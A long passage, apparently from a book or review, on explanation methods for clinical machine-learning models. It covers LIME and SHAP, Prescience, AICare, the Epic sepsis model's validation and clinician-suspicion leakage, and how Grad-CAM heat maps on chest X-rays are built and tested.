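LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes a patient with a low predicted risk of heart disease. LIME assigned −0.13 to the absence of chest pain on exercise, −0.02 to the type of chest pain and +0.19 to a flat segment on the heart tracing. These contributions add up to +0.04 even though the predicted risk was low, because LIME's figures don't have to sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. LIME also alters the copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation for the same patient.

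Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed this kind of disagreement to 14 doctors and nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The AI tool warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs set off an early warning system. For one patient, two attribution methods each listed three main factors. One method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, which the other method did not list. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

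Most of the clinicians did not mind, as long as the alert was accurate. That is a reasonable view of a tool meant mainly to send someone to the bedside. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the alert was correct. When an alert goes off in practice, nobody knows yet whether it is correct, and the listed factors are among the few things on the screen that might help a doctor decide.

Two lists can disagree without either being false, since the methods may measure different things. In the example, removing one input at a time gave 30 and 40 points, while Shapley values gave 20 and 30, and both calculations were correct. But the differences can be large. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME were one of the pairs that agreed most, yet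 their average agreement was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical results.

The top of the list may be more stable than the rest. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a numerical input into bands, such as replacing exact ages with age ranges. With three bands, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically moved, enough to reorder factors in the middle of the list, often with little change in the prediction. With five or more bands, LIME's results shifted no more than they did between two runs on the same data. The highest-ranked factors kept their positions throughout. A dashboard that shows three factors would have been less affected by this instability, but it would also have hidden it.

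### Prescience and low oxygen during surgery

Lundberg, Lee and other researchers at the University of Washington used Shapley values in Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall. It uses boosted trees fitted to minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations, with about 3,900 inputs for predictions during surgery. The screen shows the risk over the next five minutes and the factors that raise or lower it, such as the patient's body mass index or the volume of each breath. The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) claims that the system "tells you why it's concerned".

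The researchers tested Prescience on recordings of past operations. Five anaesthetists looked at the data available at various moments and estimated how much the risk of low oxygen had risen or fallen. Three of them saw Prescience's risks and explanations for the first of two sets of recordings, and the other two saw them for the second. Each judged the other set from patient data alone. The anaesthetists did better with Prescience. The researchers estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of low-oxygen events, they could anticipate 30% with its help.

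As with the EEG model, it is impossible to tell how much of this gain came from the explanations, because the anaesthetists saw either both the risk and the factors or neither. A third condition, showing the risk without the factors, would have been needed to separate their effects. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers kept only the moments when oxygen either clearly fell or clearly stayed normal. They did not measure whether patients fared better.

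The researchers checked the explanations against the model, which many studies of dashboards do not do. For two inputs, the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and the oxygen in the inhaled gas, they replaced the patient's value with a typical one and measured how much the prediction changed. The displayed contributions accounted for 92% and 81% of the variation in these changes. The check could have failed, so it is evidence of faithfulness, although it covers only two inputs. There was no reason to expect a perfect match, because Shapley values differ from the effects of replacing a single input whenever inputs interact.

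The researchers also asked four anaesthetists which factors they considered most important, and compared their answers with the factors Prescience relied on. All four named body mass index or obesity for predictions before surgery. Their agreement with Prescience shows only that its explanations are plausible.

In 2018 the university said that Prescience needed further refinement before use in operating rooms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in the field, but that the prediction models were still largely unused at the bedside.

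### Plain results, SHAP plots and clinical explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) included a recommendation without an explanation, a condition that the Prescience study lacked. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a recommendation. They saw the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with the plot and a written clinical explanation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers varied the order.

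They measured acceptance by weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the recommendation. A surgeon who plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the recommendation scores 0 and adopting it fully scores 1.

| Average score | Result only | With SHAP plot | With SHAP plot and clinical explanation |
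| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The written explanation increased acceptance about as much as the plot did. Nobody saw the text without the plot, so the text might have done as well alone. Acceptance among emergency doctors rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the plot and text, while the rise among doctors in surgical departments, from 0.48 to 0.58, was not statistically significant.

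None of these scores measures faithfulness, because clinicians could find a false but medically sound explanation, like the blood-pressure rationale on the kidney screen, just as convincing as a true one. Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice is right. If a recommendation is wrong, a rise from 0.50 to 0.73 means doctors move further towards a mistake.

Doctors' comments suggest that they tend to judge explanations by what they already believe. One heart specialist interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because its top factor "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another participant admitted at first, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but liked the format after an explanation. Presentation also affects how people judge explanations. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP against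 a simpler attribution method on members of the public and medical students. Participants said they trusted the simpler method more and understood it better, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the explanation was text or a chart.

Clinicians can accept most of a model's predictions even when many are wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each clinician rated ten cases with three kinds of explanation, and SHAP was the favourite. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A prediction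 counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Some of those hospital decisions may have been debatable, but that is unlikely to account for so many.

Bergomi and colleagues also reported that SHAP had perfect fidelity, because its explanations agreed with the black box's prediction in all 50 cases. SHAP's shares add up to the model's output by design, so this agreement does not provide the missing evidence of faithfulness. It would have been just as perfect with a badly chosen comparison group.

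*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations with safe and unsafe AI recommendations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than safe ones, but did not pay appreciably more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. How useful they said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

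### AICare

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied a much fuller dashboard called AICare in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare predicts death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. The Epic sepsis model gives a single score, whereas AICare plots the patient's risk at every visit. A list beside the curve shows each input's importance as a percentage, and clicking on an input adds its history to the graph. A DeepSeek language model writes a short summary of the main findings with advice, and another view compares the patient with other patients.

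The importance percentages come from attention weights inside the neural network, not from SHAP. Jacovi and Goldberg say researchers have to verify the faithfulness of this kind of built-in explanation. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so a doctor can't tell from the percentage alone whether the input raised or lowered the risk.

Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, took part at three hospital sites in China. Each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. Some of AICare's predictions were wrong. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AICare had no effect.

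| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence in own assessment (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | 0.774 |
| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The clinicians found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but it isn't clear that the answers improved. Accuracy rose by ten points, which is four more correct answers out of 40 assessments in each condition. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%, and both changes could easily be chance. If the juniors' decline is real, it fits the concern that a dashboard encourages less experienced staff to accept its conclusions. In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times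 as often as juniors, though there were only three juniors.

As with Prescience, the study compared the whole dashboard with no AI. The lower workload might be due to the factor list, the prediction or the use of a graph instead of a table. A graph of the same blood results without AI would have been a useful third condition.

The interviews show more about how doctors use a factor list. One physician who usually watched albumin and potassium noticed that AICare emphasised sodium and a hormone that regulates calcium, and said that this had "opened up my thinking". A chief physician lost trust when the list prioritised a kidney marker that made no sense to her in that context. Another noticed that the written summary cited a digestive disease that the patient did not have according to the record, which was on the same screen. An importance score for sodium is harder to check, because it would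 look equally reasonable whether or not sodium had affected the prediction.

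## A hospital sepsis alert that echoed doctors' own suspicions

An accurate list of the factors in a model gives a doctor no new information if those factors record what the doctor has already decided to do. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example of this risk. It estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours. Epic Systems includes the model in the records software it sells to a large share of American hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on information from Epic, that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

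### What the model used and what clinicians saw

The first version was a logistic regression, a readable kind of model that the pneumonia researchers also chose. Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, according to *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024). Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model used 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, earlier hospital visits and medication orders. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

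So the formula was a black box to outsiders because Epic kept it proprietary, not because it was too complicated to follow. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians wrote that tens of thousands of users had "transparency into how it works". Users could hover over the score to see which parameters it used, and customers could obtain details of the model's development. The public got less detail, and neither that article nor Barey's interview gives the weight of any input.

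Hospitals set up their own alerts, so clinicians in different places saw different screens. Aquino (2019) describes a pop-up at Saint Louis University Hospital that appeared at a score of 6% in the emergency department or 8% on a ward. It warned of sepsis risk, and the clinician had to open a set of sepsis orders or choose a reason for not doing so, such as treatment already under way. Ochsner Health's *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024) describes a shared list of the highest-risk patients in a Louisiana-based hospital group, showing each patient's score, a treatment timer and the status of antibiotics and lactate tests.

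The reasons for a score were harder to find. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians who had used the model. The interface showed each factor's percentage contribution, but so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and nurses in Chicago. Most had a positive or neutral view of the system, and several liked its colour coding, but they complained that alerts did not show why they had fired and could not be reopened after being closed. One nurse said this made it harder to discuss a patient with doctors.

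Ochsner Health decided to add vital signs and abnormal laboratory values to its alerts to give clinicians more context on why a patient had met the very-high-risk criteria. These values may well be useful, but they don't explain the score. A fast heart rate would appear on the alert whether it had raised the score a lot or hardly at all, and a medication order that had raised it more might not appear.

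### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). The model was also poorly calibrated, which matters because staff at Saint Louis described its scores as percentages.

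The model caught 843 of the 2,552 septic patients and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, so about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians would therefore have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with about 15 patients picked at random.

That figure of eight assumes clinicians respond only to the first alert for each patient. It also counts patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the 843 septic patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

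In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, gave two reasons why Michigan's results differed from Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said the two sides differed on what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

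Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Barey later pointed to a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which emergency patients received either standard care or care with the model's warning displayed. Septic patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner when the warning was displayed, and MetroHealth says they spent more days alive and out of hospital on average.

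This result is better evidence about patients than any AUROC, and it shows that an alert that ranks patients' risk weakly may still be worth having. But the warning went to a team of pharmacists and doctors with an agreed response, so some of the benefit may have come from the team. The trial also stopped early because the results looked good, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Ochsner Health's figures are even harder to interpret. Deaths among patients admitted with sepsis fell from 842 in 2022 to 730 in 2023, but the group was also introducing checklists, order sets and remote monitoring by nurses.

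### How a doctor's suspicion enters the score

Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, and often start antibiotics before the result arrives. These actions go into the record the model uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked how much the first version's performance depended on these actions.

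The researchers calculated the AUROC from scores the model had already produced for 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They then recalculated it using only scores from before certain events. The first three figures in the table come from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The last comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which cites the same study.

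| Scores included | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before treatment for sepsis began | 0.47 |

Before doctors had acted on a suspicion, the model could hardly distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

An extreme, hypothetical model whose only input is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics shows how the first figure can be so high. Of 100 patients, ten have sepsis and all ten eventually get antibiotics, as do nine of the other 90. Over the whole stay, each septic patient scores higher than 81 of the 90 others and ties with nine. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.95. Before any doctor has ordered antibiotics, all 100 patients have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. The model would look excellent in a test that included every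 score, although it only repeats what doctors have done.

The Epic model had many other inputs, so an order would have had a limited effect on its score. Suppose an antibiotic order adds 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. A patient has a score of 3% at 2 p.m. Her doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:10. At 2:15 the software recalculates her score as 8.5%, and the doctor receives an alert to consider sepsis.

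Two of the six clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that the model often flagged patients soon after the clinicians had recorded sepsis and begun entering orders. "I already know that, and I've already been treating them," an emergency doctor said. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported a median warning time of 0 minutes at two Houston emergency departments. In half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

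These results don't prove that orders caused the whole decline in Kamran and colleagues' study. Septic patients also get sicker with time, so they would be easier for any model to identify later in their stay. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said only that the team suspected that some of the inputs encoded clinicians' suspicion. A more direct test would change the medication orders in a patient's record, leave everything else the same and measure how far the score moved, as with the ward code on the kidney screen.

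If orders did raise the scores, a faithful list of factors would sometimes make matters worse. The list for the patient above might read "antibiotic ordered, fast heart rate, raised white cell count". Her own doctor would probably see that the first item was circular. But a doctor taking over at the end of the shift would see a colleague's suspicion and a high score, and could easily count them as two independent reasons to believe she has sepsis. Other items would be harder to recognise as signs of a colleague's judgement. For example, the model's inputs included procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors generally measure when they already suspect a bacterial infection.

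The opposite error is more dangerous. If nobody suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, the record contains no cultures or antibiotics, and the score stays lower than it would otherwise be. A list showing normal temperature and few abnormal results would explain that low score correctly, but it would also reassure the doctor about a patient whose missed sepsis the hospital bought the model to catch.

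Hospitals can prevent some redundant alerts. Ochsner Health, for example, switched off alerts for patients already on antibiotics. This spares doctors an interruption, but it doesn't raise the score of a patient everyone has overlooked.

### The second version

Epic started developing a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The model uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage.

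Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of the alert on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it locally. The first version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
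| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The second row uses only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The small falls suggest that the new model relies much less on doctors' suspicions, although its alerts were live during the study and could have prompted some of the orders that count towards the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but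 it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors often order lactate early when they are worried about sepsis, so the model may still be picking up some of their suspicion, but restricting the scores may also have changed the mix of patients.

Most alerts are still false. At Michigan, clinicians would again have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, though the new model would catch 60% of septic patients instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently. At Emory and in Oregon, clinicians would have to evaluate about four flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The burden is heavier if each score above the threshold counts separately, because there were 21 to 35 such scores for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

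Hospitals also set different alert thresholds, so a score of 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their hospitals, even patients above the highest thresholds had less than a 50% chance of sepsis. A doctor who reads the 0-to-100 score as a percentage will therefore often overestimate the risk.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that per-patient results overstate the performance of any model that scores people repeatedly. They ran the general version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method takes a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it doesn't count false alarms earlier in the stay. That gave an AUROC of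 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead tested every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each alarm, as hospitals often do, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones.

The hourly figures are closer to what a doctor experiences, because an alert requires an immediate decision. They are much worse than the AUROC of 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found for sepsis within eight hours. Local training probably explains part of the difference.

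Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, that the four-system study had since validated the current one, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. This is a fair defence of the current sepsis model, but it is less relevant to the 100 or more organisations that were still using the first version in 2025.

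A few hours' warning may also be less useful than it appears. The researchers measured it relative to when patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, but doctors may want to act earlier. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The median warning time was less than 7 hours at two of the four sites. The Sepsis-3 definition also depends on what doctors do, because it counts an infection as suspected only if they order cultures and antibiotics. As Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge, their study therefore doesn't count untreated patients with sepsis as cases.

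### Whether validation can replace explanation

Some scholars think medicine should rely on validation and stop expecting explanations. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it produces its results. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy explanations of individual predictions. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical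 use.

The history of the Epic model supports them on several points. Outside researchers exposed its weakness by comparing scores with outcomes, without needing a reason for any individual score. The factor percentages in the interface didn't reveal this weakness. The replacement performs better than the original despite being harder to read, but this is weaker evidence because Epic changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time. A readable model with the same changes might have improved as much, and Rudin wants developers to report that comparison.

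But validation produced different results depending on how it was done. Epic's own tests were validation too, and so was the whole-stay test that produced 0.87. To see why 0.62 or 0.53 was more relevant, the researchers had to know that clinicians' actions could affect the score and when those actions entered the record. Without that knowledge, a hospital could have run a large, careful test on its own patients, obtained 0.87 and bought the model. Repairing the model also required knowing which predictors it used. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely reasons for the first version's poor performance, and a developer would have to know about those predictors to remove them.

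The researchers needed general information about the tool, including its inputs, their timing and the definition of sepsis used to train it. This is compatible with the proposal of Ghassemi and colleagues, who doubt explanations given to a doctor about one patient but think explanation methods can help developers and auditors look for faults. People who have this information may still miss the problem, however. At a 2019 meeting, T. Scott Isbell, a clinical chemist at Saint Louis University Hospital, went through the model's inputs and remarked that lactate was absent. Aquino mentions in passing that the tool also looked for various drugs, and records no concern about it.

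London's comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than accurate prediction, and most of these studies don't meet it. Regulators approve a drug because patients do better with it, and of the studies described here, only the MetroHealth trial randomised patients to test whether they did better. A drug's chemistry is also the same in every hospital, whereas the sepsis model's accuracy changes with the patients and with how quickly doctors order tests, so a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in the next. Knowing why a model works would help a hospital judge whether a result from elsewhere is likely to hold.

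Critics have also defended giving doctors explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the benefits of an accurate system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a less accurate system they understand may do more good. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that interpretability should be a priority alongside empirical testing, partly because courts need to assign responsibility for harmful recommendations and biases are easier to find in a model people can read.

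The interviews partly fit the first reply. All six clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study had come to ignore the score, and four found it hard to interpret. But they also said that it was late, often wrong and no help in deciding what to do next. Showing reasons for the alert would not have made it arrive sooner. The alternative that Zhang and colleagues designed showed how uncertain each prediction was and which laboratory test would reduce that uncertainty most. The six clinicians who tried the prototype liked it, but the study did not test whether it would lead them to treat sepsis earlier.

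## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A clinician who sees "antibiotic ordered" on a sepsis alert at least knows what the factor means, but an X-ray has no named factors. A neural network receives it as a grid of brightness values, more than 100,000 even for a small image, and a list of the most influential pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Developers usually show a heat map instead, most often made with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Grad-CAM appears in 20 of the 51 clinician evaluations that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

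Developers often present heat maps as evidence that a model works for the right reasons. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), for example, describes a model that looks for 14 findings on chest X-rays. Its developers applied seven attribution methods and concluded that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy rather than quirks of the dataset. Whether a heat map can support that conclusion depends on how the software generates the map.

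### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns and combine the results over many layers. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids. A cell in one of the grids has a high value if the network has detected a certain pattern in that part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a common network for chest X-rays, DenseNet-121, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Their version turns an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

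1. For one finding, such as a collapsed lung, it calculates how much the score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly.
2. It averages these figures over each grid, which gives every pattern a single weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

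The heat in a cell is therefore

heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄)

where A₁ is the value of the first grid in that cell and w₁ is the weight of its pattern.

The addition in step 3 removes the information about which pattern the network detected. Suppose one grid responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and another to the edge of a chest drain, the plastic tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Because many training patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, both patterns raise the score. The table shows the same cell, near the side of the chest, for two hypothetical patients.

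| Pattern | Weight | Value for patient A | Value for patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge of a collapsed lung | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Edge of a chest drain | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Heat in the cell | | 2 | 2 |

Both patients' heat maps show the same red patch in the same place, but patient A has a collapsed lung, while patient B has a drain and a lung that may have fully re-expanded. The grids in a real network aren't labeled, so nobody could tell the difference from their values either.

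The location is also approximate. If an X-ray is 40 cm wide, each cell covers a square about 4 cm wide, and its value can depend on pixels outside that square. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that their map could locate a cat in a photograph without making clear why the network had called it a tiger cat. To add detail, they combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which traces influence back to individual pixels. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes.

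Because of step 4, the map also leaves out areas that lowered the score for pneumonia, such as a patch of clear lung, so a doctor sees only the evidence in favour.

For DenseNet-121, the map and the score are two forms of the same calculation. Chapagai and colleagues point out that before step 4, the sum of the 100 cells plus a constant is exactly the model's score. The map is faithful in the limited sense that it divides the score among places, as Shapley values divide a prediction among inputs. But it can't be used to independently check the score. If a skin fold looks enough like the edge of a collapsed lung to cause a false alarm, it will also produce a convincing red patch.

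### The randomization test

Researchers rarely measure the quality of their models' explanations formally. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, cites a review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described one of the best-known checks on heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a heat map can't explain what a network has learned if an untrained network would produce the same map. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and made new heat maps after each step. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the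 correct labels.

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, so the fine detail these methods add, such as the cat's stripes, may come mostly from the photograph and not from the network. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, with no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. Some other methods gave mixed results. When the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, for instance, the values in the Integrated Gradients map changed a great deal, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible, so someone looking at the picture could not have told the trained network from the damaged one.

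Plain Grad-CAM passed both tests. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the first test on their chest X-ray network. When they scrambled only the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03, where 1 would mean the same ranking of areas).

A failure may also reflect the test images as much as the method. If a picture contains only one object, a method may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures with two objects and trained each network to identify only one. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

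Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model. The map in the chest drain example would pass because scrambling the weights would change it, but it would still look the same for both patients.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* used a more demanding check. Software gradually revealed a chest X-ray, starting with the areas that the heat map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the model's prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than revealing areas at random (0.683). The researchers advised caution about this measure, partly because the maps that looked best to them scored badly. This is a weak reason, because a map can look plausible without reflecting how the model made its prediction. A better reason is that a mostly blank X-ray is unlike the model's training images, so the model's predictions for it may be arbitrary.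 SHAP has the same problem when it uses combinations of inputs that no real patient has.

### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Researchers have more often tested whether heat maps highlight the place a radiologist would point to. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others located it independently as a human benchmark. A method scored a hit if the hottest point on its map fell inside the outline drawn by the first two radiologists.

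Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate in the preprint was on average 29% below the benchmark radiologists', and 66% below for lung lesions. Performance was worst on small and irregularly shaped findings, as expected with such a coarse grid. Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines in 2026 and got a similar result. The hottest point was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

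These are measures of plausibility. A miss could mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is right and the model relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. Their model recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Some misses don't indicate a fault. *MedicalPatchNet* gives the example of an enlarged heart, where radiologists tend to outline the whole organ while heat maps highlight the edges that distinguish it from a normal one.

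Judging heat maps by how well they agree with radiologists can also favor the wrong map. Suppose a model has learned to detect fractures from the laterality marker, the letter L or R that shows which side of the patient is which. A radiologist would think a false map that highlights the bones looks right, and would find a map that highlights the letter absurd even though it correctly shows what the model used.

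The same objection applies to the claim about PulmoSight-XAI. Its maps for collapsed lung fell on the margin of the lung, where a radiologist would look, but a chest drain often lies there too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers for collapsed lung did worse on two public datasets when the researchers excluded X-rays with drains, so PulmoSight-XAI may have been detecting the drain. Its developers also made maps only for patients who had the finding, although maps of false alarms would have been a harder test.

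### Plausible maps for wrong findings

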